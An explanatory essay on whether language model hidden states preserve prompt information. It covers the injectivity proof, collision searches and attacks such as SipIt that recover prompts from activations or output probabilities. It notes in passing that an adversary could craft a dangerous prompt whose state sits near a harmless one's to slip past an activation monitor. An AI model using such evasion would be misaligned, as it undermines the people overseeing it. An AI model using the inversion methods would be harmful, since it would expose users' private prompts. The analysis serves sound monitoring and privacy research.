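# Information loss in language model representations and the limits of activation monitoring

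## What it means for a model's internal state to lose information

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text one token at a time. A token is a word, part of a word or punctuation mark from a fixed vocabulary, and the prompt is the whole sequence of tokens the model has processed so far. The model passes the prompt through dozens of layers to make a prediction. For each token, each layer produces a long list of numbers called a hidden state, or activation. An activation monitor is any detector that uses hidden states to flag behaviour, such as deception or a request for help with a weapon. The simplest kind is a probe, a small classifier that developers train to predict a label from hidden states.

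Such a monitor can tell two prompts apart only if their hidden states differ and its own calculation responds to the difference. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that distinct prompts almost surely produce distinct hidden states, and called those states "the prompt in disguise". Badger (2026), in *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language*, asked how much of the input a language model retains and answered "not very much". These results are compatible, though they seem to disagree, because the papers use different senses of "retain" and their recovery experiments start from different sets of states.

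### From prompt to prediction

A decoder-only transformer, the design behind most current assistants, first looks up a vector for each token in a learned table. A vector is a list of numbers, 4,096 of them in Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta. In the design that Nikolaou and colleagues analyse, the model then adds a second vector that depends on the token's position. (Many newer models add position information during attention instead.) The resulting vectors are called embeddings. If the prompt is "defuse a bomb" and each word is one token, the embedding at "bomb" contains no information about "defuse", so the prompt "build a bomb" would give exactly the same vector there.

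*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes moving information from one token's position to another's as the fundamental action of an attention head. At each position, the head multiplies the current vector by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. In the phrase "defuse a bomb", it takes the dot product of the query at "bomb" with the keys at "defuse", "a" and "bomb" itself, then turns the results into positive weights that sum to one. It uses those weights to average the three values, multiplies the average by another learned matrix, and adds the result to the vector at "bomb". Each layer runs many heads in parallel. No position can draw on later ones, so information can't flow from "bomb" back to "defuse".

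The feed-forward step comes next and processes each position separately. It expands the position's vector into a longer one, applies a simple nonlinear function to each entry, shrinks the result back to the original length and adds it to the vector it started with.

Since every step adds to what was there before, the vector at each position is a running sum, which researchers call the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write it out. With normalization left aside, the state after layer L is:

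*embedding + (attention output + feed-forward output of layer 1) + … + (attention output + feed-forward output of layer L)*

Whatever one layer adds stays in the sum unless a later layer cancels it. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some components do this by adding the negative of what is already there, which frees up room. After the last layer, the model normalizes the vector at the final position and multiplies it by a matrix with one row per vocabulary token. This gives one score per token, called a logit, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities for the next token.

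### The last token and the full set of states

Llama-3-8B has 32 layers, so even a three-token prompt produces 96 hidden states, and "the hidden state" is ambiguous unless we specify which one. The last-token state is the vector at the final position of a given layer. It matters most for prediction, and *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, 2025) points out that the final position is the only one that draws on the whole prompt. The full set of states contains the vectors at every position in the layer.

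Because attention runs only one way, the state at each position doesn't depend on later words. "Build a bomb" and "build a boat" therefore have identical states at "build" and at "a", in every layer. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) describes the states of distinct prompts as almost surely distinct "at all token positions". That is true when the states at all positions are compared as a single set, but not at every individual position if the prompts share an opening.

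If two prompts have different last-token states, their full sets of states also differ, because the full set includes the last-token state. The reverse does not follow, so a result about the last-token state is stronger, and Nikolaou and colleagues prove this stronger result. However, SipIt, their algorithm for reconstructing a prompt, needs the full set, and they leave efficient recovery from the last-token state alone to future work. *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (2026) defines its symbol as the last-token state but then wrongly describes SipIt as reconstructing the prompt from it. This error matters in practice because logging the states at every position exposes users to SipIt in a way that logging one vector per prompt does not.

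Badger froze a small transformer trained on next-token prediction, then trained a second network to reconstruct 512-token passages from a single vector, the transformer's last-token state. The second network got about 5% of the tokens right, compared with 4.67% when an untrained transformer replaced the trained one. This result is compatible with SipIt's exact reconstructions because SipIt had a separate vector for every token.

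### Collisions, preimages and bits

Suppose a toy model accepts only four prompts and its hidden state is a single number. The table shows that number for each prompt before and after rounding, and whether a crude monitor flags it. The monitor flags any rounded state above 2.5.

| Prompt | State | Rounded state | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|
| bake a cake | 1.0 | 1 | no |
| fix a bike | 2.0 | 2 | no |
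| defuse a bomb | 3.0 | 3 | yes |
| build a bomb | 3.2 | 3 | yes |

A map is injective if it never sends two different inputs to the same output. The map from prompt to state is injective here because the four prompts produce four different numbers. The map from prompt to rounded state is many-to-one because the two bomb prompts both map to 3, which is called a collision. The preimage of an output is the set of inputs that produce it. The preimage of the rounded state 3 contains "defuse a bomb" and "build a bomb", while the preimage of the unrounded state 3.2 contains only "build a bomb".

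Computers store numbers to limited precision, so exact equality is an unreliable test and experimenters usually allow a tolerance. With a tolerance of 0.25, the two bomb prompts already share a preimage before any rounding. Nikolaou and colleagues use a far tighter tolerance, counting a practical collision only when every coordinate of two states agrees to about one part in 100,000.

Entropy measures uncertainty about a variable in bits, and it is the most information about that variable that can be lost. For a variable X whose values have probabilities p, it is H(X) = −Σ p log₂ p. Four equally likely prompts have an entropy of 2 bits, equivalent to two yes-or-no questions. Mutual information is how much knowing another variable Z reduces the uncertainty about X on average. It is I(X; Z) = H(X) − H(X | Z), where H(X | Z) is the average uncertainty that remains. The unrounded state identifies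 the prompt, so it gives the full 2 bits of mutual information. The rounded state leaves one bit of uncertainty half of the time, so it gives 1.5 bits. The monitor's verdict always leaves two candidates, so it gives 1 bit.

The figures fall at each stage, and by the data-processing inequality they can never rise. If Z depends on X only through Y, then I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y). No calculation on a stored state can therefore recover a distinction between prompts that is already missing from the state.

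Discarding information harms a monitor only when it merges inputs that have different labels. Suppose the label is "dangerous", which is true of "build a bomb" and false of the other prompts. The label's entropy is 0.81 bits, and the unrounded state provides all of it. The rounded state provides only 0.31 bits because it no longer separates building from defusing. The verdict also provides 0.31 bits, since merging the cake with the bike loses half a bit about the prompt but no information about whether it is dangerous. A monitor with a threshold of 3.1 on the unrounded state would classify every prompt correctly, even though its yes-or-no output discards most of the information in the state.

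Two cautions apply when using these ideas on real models. First, mutual information ignores the distance between states. If the last two states in the toy map were 3.0 and 3.0000001, the mutual information would still be 2 bits, even though a tiny amount of noise would erase the difference. Second, the data processing inequality applies only when each stage is computed entirely from the one before it. Each layer computes its full set of states from the full set below, so in exact arithmetic the full set can only keep or lose information about the prompt as depth increases. The last token's state can gain information, because it starts as the embedding of one token and attention then adds information from the others.

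### Why the parts look lossy

Several components of a transformer, taken separately, are many-to-one, meaning that they can turn different inputs into the same output. The clearest example is normalization, which each block applies to its input to keep the numbers in a manageable range. Gupta, Ozdemir and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm*, break the standard version, LayerNorm, into three steps: subtract the vector's average from every entry, scale the result to length one, and multiply by a constant. The vectors (1, 2, 3), (2, 4, 6) and (11, 12, 13) all become roughly (−1.22, 0, 1.22). *Layer Normalization* (2016) had already noted that rescaling an individual input leaves the result unchanged, and Gupta and colleagues show that the learned parameters applied afterward cannot restore the lost information. In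 practice, implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator, which preserves a faint trace of the length but none of the average. Losing the average may matter little, since Gupta and colleagues found that hidden states in the seven models they measured have almost no such component to begin with. RMSNorm, the variant used in the Llama models, does not subtract the average, so it discards only the length.

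Attention merges inputs by averaging. Equal weights on the values 1 and 3 give 2, and so do equal weights on 2 and 2. The nonlinear functions in the feed-forward step merge inputs too. The classic choice, ReLU, turns every negative number into zero. Newer models mostly use smooth functions such as SiLU, defined as x/(1 + e^(−x)). SiLU is not one-to-one either, because it dips below zero and comes back up, so −0.5 and about −2.51 both give about −0.19.

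Badger also argues from training that many prompts have the same best continuation, and that a model that needs only a handful of earlier tokens to predict well has no evident reason to keep the others in recoverable form. This is a fair account of what training rewards, but it does not establish that different prompts produce the same state. Nikolaou and colleagues took 10,000 random openings from Wikipedia and ended each with the same sentence about a quick brown fox jumping over the lazy dog, cut off just before "dog", so that the continuation was always the same. The last-token states still all differed. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization (2026)* sketches an extension of the injectivity proof to the model's output, which implies that even the complete list of next-token probabilities would almost surely differ between any two prompts, again in exact arithmetic.

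### Why lossy parts do not settle the matter

The residual stream can keep information that a block loses. Each block normalizes a copy of the stream, computes something from the copy and adds the result to the original. Normalization removes the copy's length and average, but the original still has both when the result is added. The addition could still cancel the difference between two prompts, erasing that information from the state.

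A function can be many-to-one in general but injective on the inputs it actually receives. Squaring is many-to-one on the number line, because 2 and −2 both give 4, but it is injective on the set {1, 2, 3, −5}. A language model, likewise, only has to handle the vectors that arise from prompts, and with a fixed vocabulary and a maximum length there are finitely many prompts. A vocabulary of 128,000 tokens allows about two quadrillion prompts of three tokens, but a continuous space has room for any finite number of distinct points. Von Strauss stresses that the injectivity results depend on this finiteness.

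Having enough room to give every prompt a different internal state doesn't guarantee that a model will do so. A map that sent every prompt to zero could have just as much room. Nikolaou and colleagues proved that, for weights that start out random and go through ordinary training, the probability that any two different prompts produce the same state is zero.

Badger accepts that language models are invertible on a finite set of inputs. He distinguishes this from strict invertibility, which must hold over all possible vectors and which transformers lack, and from practical invertibility, which requires that someone can find the inverse with a reasonable amount of computing (he sets the limit at about 96 hours on a V100, an older data-centre chip). His "not very much" refers to practical recovery. It is evidence of what a particular decoder could extract with limited computing, but it doesn't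 set an upper bound, because a better decoder might extract more.

### Three places where inputs can merge

Between a prompt and a monitor's verdict there are three places where two inputs can become one.

Two different prompts may produce the same internal state. In exact arithmetic, this almost never happens to the last-token state once attention has mixed in information from earlier tokens. When it does happen, a monitor that reads only that state cannot tell the prompts apart.

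Rounding may merge distinct states. Hardware stores each number in a fixed number of bits, so the set of possible states is also finite, and operators often use fewer bits to save memory. When von Strauss rounded the hidden states of Llama and Qwen models to 8 bits per number, he found no collisions among his sampled prompts. At 4 bits, he found a modest number. Storing more bits fixes the problem but takes more memory.

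Finally, the readout may merge states that were still distinct after rounding, since a probe reduces thousands of numbers to a single score. The readout also includes the choice of which position to read. A monitor that reads only the state at the word "a" cannot distinguish "a bomb" from "a boat", because the differing word comes later, although the model's full set of states does distinguish them. Nikolaou and colleagues argue that if a probe fails, "it is not because the information is missing". This is right for states in exact arithmetic, where the failure comes from the readout. But a deployed monitor receives rounded states, and rounding could have removed the information. In that case, retraining the probe would not recover it.

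## Why distinct prompts almost surely get distinct states

The claim that exact arithmetic almost never merges two prompts rests on a theorem that Nikolaou and colleagues posted in October 2025 and published at ICLR, a machine learning conference, in 2026. Write θ for the model's parameters, meaning all the numbers that training adjusts, and r(s; θ) for the last-token state that prompt s produces in the final layer. Training starts from random parameters and applies T steps of gradient descent, each of which nudges every parameter in the direction that reduces the model's prediction error. With probability one, the trained parameters θ_T satisfy

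*r(s; θ_T) ≠ r(s′; θ_T) for every pair of different prompts s and s′*

up to the model's maximum prompt length. "Almost surely" refers to the random draw of the starting parameters. The prompts aren't random at all, so the guarantee covers every pair of them, and not just most pairs. An earlier proof by Denis Sutter and colleagues covered only the full set of states, and only in untrained models.

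The proof fixes two prompts and treats the parameters as variables, whereas the earlier discussion of many-to-one components fixed the parameters and varied the vectors.

### Real-analytic functions and measure zero

A function is real-analytic if, near every point, a convergent power series equals it exactly. Polynomials and the exponential function are examples. The values of a real-analytic function on any small interval determine its values everywhere, so if it is zero throughout a small interval, it is zero everywhere. ReLU is not real-analytic, because it is zero for all negative numbers but rises for positive ones.

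A set has measure zero if it takes up no volume. A curve drawn on a square has no area, so a point chosen at random from the square lands on the curve with probability zero, although someone could still pick a point on the curve on purpose. The random choice must have a density, which means that its probability is spread over a region and not concentrated on particular values. Gaussian and uniform distributions have densities, but a distribution that returns the value 1 with probability 0.5 does not.

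A standard result is that a real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero. In a toy model with two parameters, a and b, one prompt might have the state a and another the state b². The squared distance between the states is then (a − b²)², which is zero only on the parabola a = b². Randomly drawn parameters fall on that parabola with probability zero.

### From the toy model to a transformer

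For a real model, the squared distance between the two states is

*h(θ) = ‖r(s; θ) − r(s′; θ)‖²*

and the prompts collide exactly when h(θ) = 0. To use the standard result, Nikolaou and colleagues first show that h is real-analytic. Matrix multiplication uses only sums and products. Softmax divides an exponential by a sum of exponentials, which is never zero. LayerNorm divides by the square root of the variance plus a small positive constant, so it never divides by zero either. GELU and SiLU, the smooth activation functions in most current feed-forward steps, are analytic as well. Adding, multiplying or chaining analytic functions gives another analytic function, and so does dividing them when the denominator is never zero. The whole calculation from parameters to last-token state therefore qualifies, and so does h.

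The proof does not require any component to be one-to-one. LayerNorm, for example, maps (1, 2, 3) and (11, 12, 13) to the same vector, but the proof does not involve inverting it.

Each pair of prompts therefore collides either for every setting of the parameters or only on a set of measure zero. A single setting that separates the pair rules out the first case.

If two prompts end in different tokens or have different lengths, it is easy to find parameter values that give them different states. With all the attention and feed-forward weights set to zero, the blocks add nothing to the residual stream, so the last-token state is just the token's vector plus the position's vector. Giving the two final tokens, or their positions, different vectors then separates the prompts.

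A pair such as "defuse a bomb" and "build a bomb" is harder to handle, because the last tokens match and only attention can carry the difference to the final position. Nikolaou and colleagues switch off everything except one attention head in the first block. They give "defuse" and "bomb" the same nonzero vector, every other token the zero vector, and the first and last positions their own vectors. They choose the head's matrices so that the last position attends almost entirely to the first place where the prompts differ.

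To see the effect, leave normalization aside and suppose that the head puts 99% of its attention on the first word and splits the rest evenly between the other two. It reads a value of 1 from "defuse" and "bomb" and a value of 0 from anything else. Its output at "bomb" is then 0.995 for "defuse a bomb" and 0.005 for "build a bomb". The states differ, so h is not zero everywhere. (The published construction overlooks one case. For "build a bomb" and "bomb a bomb", the mismatched word in the second prompt is also the final word, so both prompts get the same value at the mismatch. Swapping the roles of the two prompts fixes this.)

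A model with these parameters would be useless, but the argument only requires that one setting separate the two prompts. Because h is analytic, the settings that fail to separate them then have measure zero. The number of pairs is enormous but finite, so the settings that fail for at least one pair also have measure zero. Random starting parameters therefore almost surely give every prompt a distinct state.

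### Why training does not create collisions

In principle, training could still move the parameters onto the collision set. An update rule that reset every parameter to zero would do so in one step.

Gradient descent replaces θ with θ − η∇L(θ), where L is the prediction error, ∇L is its gradient and η is the step size. With one parameter and L = θ²/2, the gradient is θ, so each step multiplies θ by 1 − η. At η = 0.1, a step makes a range of starting values 10% narrower but doesn't collapse it to a single point. A step sends every starting value to 0 only when η = 1.

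With many parameters, the Jacobian determinant measures how much a step stretches or shrinks a small volume. Where it is nonzero, the step is locally reversible and cannot flatten a region that has volume into one that has none. The determinant is itself a real-analytic function of θ, so once again a single point where it is nonzero is enough. Nikolaou and colleagues calculate it with all parameters set to zero and get

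*(1 − η²‖w‖²)^d*

where d is the length of a hidden state and w is the difference between a uniform distribution over the vocabulary and the training target. The length of w is always below 1, so the determinant is positive for any step size between 0 and 1. This is why the theorem restricts step sizes to that range, and the learning rates that developers use are far smaller anyway.

The parameters therefore still have a density after one step and, by induction, after any finite number of steps. This holds however developers group the training examples into batches.

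The proof depends on the number of steps being finite. In the one-parameter example, infinitely many steps at η = 0.1 would take every starting value to 0. After 1,000 steps, two values that started 1 apart are still about 10⁻⁴⁶ apart, and the proof requires only that they differ.

### What the theorem assumes

The proof relies on these conditions:

- The model is a decoder-only transformer with at least one attention head per block and at least four numbers in each hidden state.
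- It adds a learned vector for each position to the token's embedding.
- Its activation functions are real-analytic, and the constant inside LayerNorm is positive.
- The vocabulary and the maximum prompt length are finite.
- The starting parameters come from a distribution with a density.
- Training uses finitely many gradient descent steps, with step sizes between 0 and 1, on the standard cross-entropy loss.
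- All arithmetic is exact.

The minimum of four numbers comes from the attention construction, which needs three mutually perpendicular vectors that stay the same when LayerNorm subtracts the average. Every practical model easily meets this minimum, but some of the other conditions fit current models less well.

Nikolaou and colleagues surveyed 18 models, including versions of Llama, Mistral, Gemma, Qwen and DeepSeek, and found that all of them use analytic activation functions. But seven are mixture-of-experts models, such as Mixtral and DeepSeek-V3, in which a router sends each token to a few of many feed-forward networks. The router's choice switches abruptly as the parameters change, so the model as a whole is not analytic even though each network is. This proof therefore doesn't rule out collisions in such models, though they may not have any.

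The condition on positions matters in practice. Llama and Qwen models use rotary position encoding, which rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on the position but does not change the values. Suppose a prompt consists of one token repeated, with nothing before it. Every position starts with the same vector, and any weighted average of identical values is that same value, so every position has the same state in every layer. The prompts "bomb" and "bomb bomb" then have identical last-token states whatever the parameters are. Putting a start-of-text token before each prompt, as Llama models do, lets the states differ, because the share of attention on the start token can vary with the number of repetitions.

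Standard practice also departs slightly from the requirement that the initial parameters have a density. Developers usually initialize LayerNorm's scales to exactly 1 and many other parameters to exactly 0. The separating settings described above can keep those values, so the result for untrained models still holds. The result for trained models would need a further argument, which the paper does not give.

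Nikolaou and colleagues describe several ways to produce collisions deliberately. One is to give two tokens exactly the same embedding, which makes any two prompts collide if they differ only by swapping one token for the other. This could also happen by accident. If a developer adds two new tokens to a vocabulary and starts both from the same vector, they are indistinguishable as inputs until further training separates them. A second method is to make two position vectors equal and tune the remaining weights to suppress any other trace of position, so that prompts that differ only at those two positions can collide. They also list quantization and non-smooth activation functions as possible causes, since the analytic argument covers neither.

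### Each layer, and other optimizers

Monitors often read a middle layer, but the main theorem concerns the last one. In *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, von Strauss (2025) later worked out the argument for each layer separately. He proves that, for any given layer, the parameter settings at which some pair of prompts shares a last-token state make up either the whole parameter space or a set of measure zero. In the second case, the injective settings are open and dense. "Open" means that a small enough change to an injective model leaves it injective, and "dense" means that every model with a collision has injective models arbitrarily close to it.

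This result doesn't determine which case a layer falls into, so showing that a layer is in the good case still requires a separating setting. The attention construction above provides one for every layer from the first block onward, since it uses only a head in that block. The embedding layer is in the bad case because its last vector never depends on earlier words. Every layer of a rotary model with no start token is also in the bad case, because no setting separates the repeated-token prompts. If all the layers are in the good case, almost every setting makes all of them injective at once.

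Von Strauss's theorem also covers training rules other than gradient descent, as long as the update never moves a region with positive volume into a set with zero volume. He argues that this includes Adam, an optimizer widely used for language models, which adjusts each step using running averages of past gradients and their squares. He treats those averages as extra variables alongside the parameters and says the combined update typically meets the condition.

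The paper makes this argument in a remark rather than a full proof, and the argument has a gap. Adam's running averages usually start at exactly zero, so the parameters and averages together initially have no joint density. The gap may well be repairable, since the parameters are still random.

Von Strauss excludes some common training practices from the theorem: clipping of weights or gradients, hard projections (which force parameters back into a permitted range) and low-precision updates. Clipping a weight at 1, for example, sends every larger value to exactly 1, and the proof has to exclude this kind of pile-up. Low precision causes a more basic problem because a computer can store only finitely many parameter settings. Any finite set has measure zero, so "measure zero" no longer separates rare settings from common ones. He describes injectivity under these conditions as an open problem.

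Because computers round numbers, no real model satisfies the assumptions exactly. Given the theorem, collisions would be surprising, but we have to test a particular trained model to find out whether it has any.

### Searching real models for collisions

Nikolaou and colleagues sampled 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, two large collections of mostly web text, and Python code on GitHub. They compared the last-token states of every pair of prompts, about 5 billion pairs, and found no collisions in any model or layer. The table shows the smallest distance they found between any two states. The first three columns of figures come from their comparison of layers. The last column shows only the full-precision results from a separate comparison of quantized and full-precision models.

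| Model | First layer | Middle layer | Final layer | Final layer, in the quantization comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.001 | 0.129 | 0.620 | 1.274 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 0.002 | 0.187 | 1.274 | 1.136 |
| Phi-4-mini-instruct | 0.014 | 1.336 | 9.020 | 8.780 |
| TinyStories-33M | 0.029 | 1.434 | 2.793 | not reported |

The two final-layer columns should match if they describe the same models and prompts, but they differ. For Llama, one figure is about twice the other. The paper doesn't explain the difference, which could come from using different samples of prompts. This doesn't affect the conclusion that there were no collisions, but it is a reason not to treat any of these minima as a precise property of a model.

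The paper's charts mark a collision threshold at a distance of 10⁻⁶. The smallest distance between two Llama states is about 1,000 times this threshold in the first layer and 620,000 times in the last. But an absolute distance means little without the size of the states. The formal test adjusts for size by requiring every coordinate to agree to about one part in 100,000. For two states of length 100, it could count a distance of 0.001 as a collision. No pair met that test either.

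The distances between states grow from layer to layer, which Nikolaou and colleagues take as a sign that deeper blocks sharpen the distinctions between prompts. But von Strauss found that in Llama-3 and Qwen models the length of the states also grows with depth, often steeply in the last few layers. When he divided the distances by the average length, they stayed roughly flat. (He used the distance from each prompt to its nearest neighbour and reported the lowest 1%, which is less sensitive to outliers than the single smallest distance.) Most of the apparent sharpening in those models is therefore a change of scale, which still helps against noise of a fixed size but doesn't move the states further apart relative to their length.

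Von Strauss also searched for collisions, using 100,000 texts from film reviews and web pages. He counted two states as colliding only if they were identical in every stored bit, and he found no collisions at full precision, which here meant a 16-bit format that had already rounded the states somewhat. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, pairs within 0.01 of each other appeared only in the early layers and disappeared by the middle of the model. He also trained a small GPT-2 model from scratch and found that the normalized distance at its final layer stayed at about 0.2 ± 0.04, with no drift over training. This is limited but direct evidence that ordinary training doesn't steadily push prompts together, though it involves finite precision, which the theorem leaves out.

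### Harder tests

Random prompts are mostly about different things, so their states unsurprisingly differ. The closest pairs are more informative. In Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, Nikolaou and colleagues found that these were mostly near-identical pieces of Python code, with extra blank lines at the end of one piece in each pair. One such pair was 1.274 apart in Llama's final layer, and one in Mistral was 1.146 apart. They found no comparably close pairs with clearly different content.

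They then ran an exhaustive test on GPT-2 Small and Gemma 3 1B. They took the 10 prompts whose last-token states were closest, appended each token in the vocabulary in turn, and compared the resulting states. They again found no collisions. The paper reports more than 343 billion pairs per model, but that figure fits only Gemma, whose vocabulary allows about 34 billion pairs of tokens for each prompt. If the comparisons were within each prompt, GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens would give about 12.6 billion pairs in total.

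The test is exhaustive only over the last token. Continuations of the same prompt differ only in that token, and its embedding goes straight into the residual stream at the position being compared, so this difference should be among the easiest to preserve. A difference earlier in the prompt has to reach the last position through attention.

The quick-brown-fox experiment described earlier is more demanding in this respect, because its prompts differ only before their shared ending. Attention carried the difference across the whole ending, and the smallest distances in Llama-3.1-8B were 0.046 in the first layer, 0.733 in the middle and 6.227 in the last.

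### What a sample can miss

Finding no collisions among 5 billion pairs shows that collisions are rare among prompts like those in the sample, but not that there are none. If one pair in a trillion collided, a search of 5 billion random pairs would almost certainly find no collisions. Yet with a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, prompts of just three tokens would contain about 2 × 10¹⁸ colliding pairs. Von Strauss likewise acknowledges that his own search supports injectivity over the full set of prompts but doesn't prove it.

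Both searches relied mainly on ordinary text and code, but someone trying to evade a monitor could deliberately search for a dangerous prompt whose state lies close to that of a harmless one. Such a prompt might look like gibberish. The smallest distance in a random sample is therefore at best an upper limit on the smallest distance an adversary could find.

### No lower bound on the distance

The theorem excludes only a distance of exactly zero between states. If a model is injective on a finite set of prompts, the smallest distance between any two of their states, called the separation margin, is positive. But the proof gives no estimate of this margin, so a margin of 10⁻⁴⁰ would satisfy the theorem as well as a margin of 1.

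Von Strauss proves that if a disturbance moves each state by less than half the margin, no two states can merge. At exactly half the margin, the two closest states could merge by both moving to the midpoint between them.

For long prompts, a counting argument shows that the margin must be tiny. Suppose a model has a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens and states of 4,096 numbers, and every state lies within a distance R of the origin. If the states were all at least m apart, balls of radius m/2 around them would not overlap, and they would all fit inside one ball of radius R + m/2. Comparing volumes gives an upper bound on m. For prompts of 4,096 tokens, the bound is about R/64,000. Each additional 4,096 tokens divides the bound by another 128,000. At 40,960 tokens, it is below 10⁻⁵⁰ × R.

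Most of these prompts are random strings that nobody would type, and the argument doesn't show which ones have states that are close together. But it does show that some pairs of long prompts have states that differ by far less than the rounding error of an ordinary 32-bit number, however well separated the sampled prompts appear.

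## Recovering the prompt from internal states

If every prompt produces a different state, anyone with a state and a copy of the model could in principle find the prompt by running the model on every possible prompt until one produced that state. For a prompt of 20 tokens from GPT-2's vocabulary, that could take about 10⁹⁴ attempts. Nikolaou and colleagues avoid this search with SipIt, an algorithm that recovers the prompt one token at a time.

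### How SipIt works

SipIt relies on attention running only one way, so the token at each position and the tokens before it determine the hidden state there. Suppose the vocabulary contains only a, b and c, and each hidden state is a single number. An attacker has the states 1.0 and 2.3 from an unknown two-token prompt. With a copy of the model, the attacker can compute the state that each candidate token would produce.

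| Position | Tokens already recovered | State if a | State if b | State if c | Observed state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | a | 1.4 | 2.3 | 2.9 | 2.3 |

Only "a" gives 1.0 at the first position. The attacker keeps it, runs the model on "a a", "a b" and "a c", and finds that only "a b" gives 2.3 at the second position, so the prompt is "a b".

In the worst case, the attacker tries every token at every position, so the number of trials is the prompt length times the vocabulary size, or about a million for a 20-token GPT-2 prompt. The injectivity theorem guarantees that, with probability one, only the true token matches at each step.

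The order in which SipIt tries candidate tokens affects its speed but not its result. The fast version uses an adjustable vector in place of the unknown token's embedding and follows gradients to bring the resulting state closer to the observed one. After each adjustment, it tries the nearest real token that it has not yet ruled out.

Nikolaou and colleagues prove that SipIt recovers the prompt even from inexact states, as long as the error at each position is less than half the smallest gap between the states of any two candidate tokens there. At the second position in the table, the smallest gap is 0.6, between b and c, so SipIt still identifies the correct token if the error is below 0.3. An observed state of 2.5 is still closest to b, but a state of 2.7 is closest to c, which would lead the attacker to compute all later candidates from the wrong prefix.

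This condition is much easier to meet than one based on the separation margin over all prompts, because it compares only prompts that share a prefix and differ in their last token. By the counting argument, the margin must be tiny for long prompts, but 128,000 candidates can still be well separated in a space of 4,096 dimensions. Errors also don't accumulate along the prompt, because each correct match gives the exact token needed to compute the next candidates.

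### Tests of exact recovery

Nikolaou and colleagues ran SipIt on GPT-2 Small with 100 prompts of 20 tokens, 90% of them meaningful sentences and the rest random tokens. It recovered every token in an average of 28 seconds per prompt, though the times varied widely. Trying candidates in random order also recovered everything but took 3,890 seconds. HardPrompts, an earlier gradient-based method for finding prompts, took over 6,000 seconds and recovered none of them. With prompts of 20 to 200 tokens, SipIt was only slightly slower on the last layer than on the first.

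Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, independently ran the released code on 100 ten-token web excerpts. The code recovered all of them from GPT-2 Small's last layer, at 0.65 seconds per token. They also built a variant that finishes optimizing the free vector before converting it to a real token. This variant recovered 66.9% of prompts exactly with 1,000 optimization steps and 2,000 candidate tokens per position. With 2,000 steps and 10,000 candidates, it recovered 97.5% of a smaller sample.

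The variant's errors came from its search. Most involved common words and punctuation, such as "the", "and" and the comma, whose embeddings lie so close together that a slightly inaccurate vector is nearest to the wrong token's embedding. Names, technical terms and digits were easier to recover. An attacker can detect a failure without knowing the original text, because a wrong token reproduces the observed state badly. By the end of a prompt, the accumulated mismatch was about ten orders of magnitude larger for failed recoveries than for exact ones.

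Nikolaou and colleagues also tested SipIt on Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B with 4-bit weights, using 50 prompts of 10 tokens. It recovered every prompt, trying an average of 0.19% of Mistral's vocabulary and 0.21% of Llama's, or roughly 60 and 270 tokens per position. They present this as a test of robustness to quantization. However, if the same 4-bit model produces both the observed states and the candidate states, rounding affects both equally and creates no mismatch. In that case, the result shows that these candidates still produce distinct states with 4-bit weights, not that SipIt tolerates errors in the observed states.

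Deliberately added noise is a more direct test of that tolerance. *DeepInvert* (2026) examines DPNR, a defence that adds random noise to hidden states before anyone outside sees them. The noise averaged 0.056 in both models compared. Typical state values were about 6.5 times larger than the noise in LLaMA3-8B but only 1.5 times larger in Qwen3.5-27B, and the inversion attacks were less successful on Qwen. This fits the half-gap condition, although the size of a state is only a rough guide to the gaps between candidates, and the two models differ in other ways too.

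### Why the last-token state is not enough

SipIt needs the state at every position because the attacker uses each state to check one token. Given only the final state, 2.3, the attacker in the toy example could not confirm that the first token was "a" before moving on to the second, and would have to try all nine two-token prompts. The number of possible prompts grows exponentially with length, which is why Nikolaou and colleagues have no efficient exact method for recovering a prompt from the last-token state alone.

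The full set of states also permits approximate recovery of much longer prompts. In *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, Dong, Meng and colleagues (2025) reconstructed a 4,112-token medical consultation from the middle layer of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The reconstruction scored 86.88 out of 100 on token F1, which combines the share of recovered tokens that are correct with the share of original tokens recovered. Their method first estimates the input embeddings and then chooses the matching tokens. Directly optimizing the choice of tokens failed in deeper layers, so the obstacle there was again the search for the right tokens.

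Dong and colleagues point out that an outside auditor who receives hidden states for safety monitoring could use them to read users' prompts, even without the model's weights. They trained a separate network on hidden states from their own prompts, and it reached a token F1 of 81.6 on inputs of about 1,000 tokens. A developer who shares the full set of states with a monitoring company is therefore, in practice, sharing much of the prompt text.

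### Recovery from the model's outputs

Other attacks use only what a model returns to its users. In *Language Model Inversion* (ICLR 2024), Morris, Zhao and colleagues trained a network on 2.33 million instructions to reconstruct prompts from a model's list of next-token probabilities. It recovered 27% of held-out prompts exactly from Llama-2 7B, but only about 10% of coding prompts and 6% of conversational prompts from two sets unlike its training data.

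They also showed that information about earlier words remains in the probabilities of tokens the model would almost never choose. In each of 100 Wikipedia texts, they replaced one word in the first sentence with a synonym and compared the model's predictions at later positions. The overall change in the probabilities, which mostly reflects likely tokens, faded with distance from the swap, but differences persisted when they compared the stored 16-bit numbers bit by bit.

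Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, made such attacks both cheaper and more accurate. Let h be the normalized last-token state from the final layer, and let wᵢ be the row for token i in the matrix that produces the logits. Softmax divides every token's exponentiated logit by the same sum, so this sum cancels when we subtract two log-probabilities:

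*log pᵢ − log pⱼ = (wᵢ − wⱼ) · h*

Each such difference is one linear equation in the entries of h. If h has 4,096 entries, 4,096 independent differences determine it. An attacker who doesn't know the matrix can still recover h up to a fixed linear transformation, which a trained network can learn to handle. In exact arithmetic, the full list of next-token probabilities therefore contains the same information as the normalized state.

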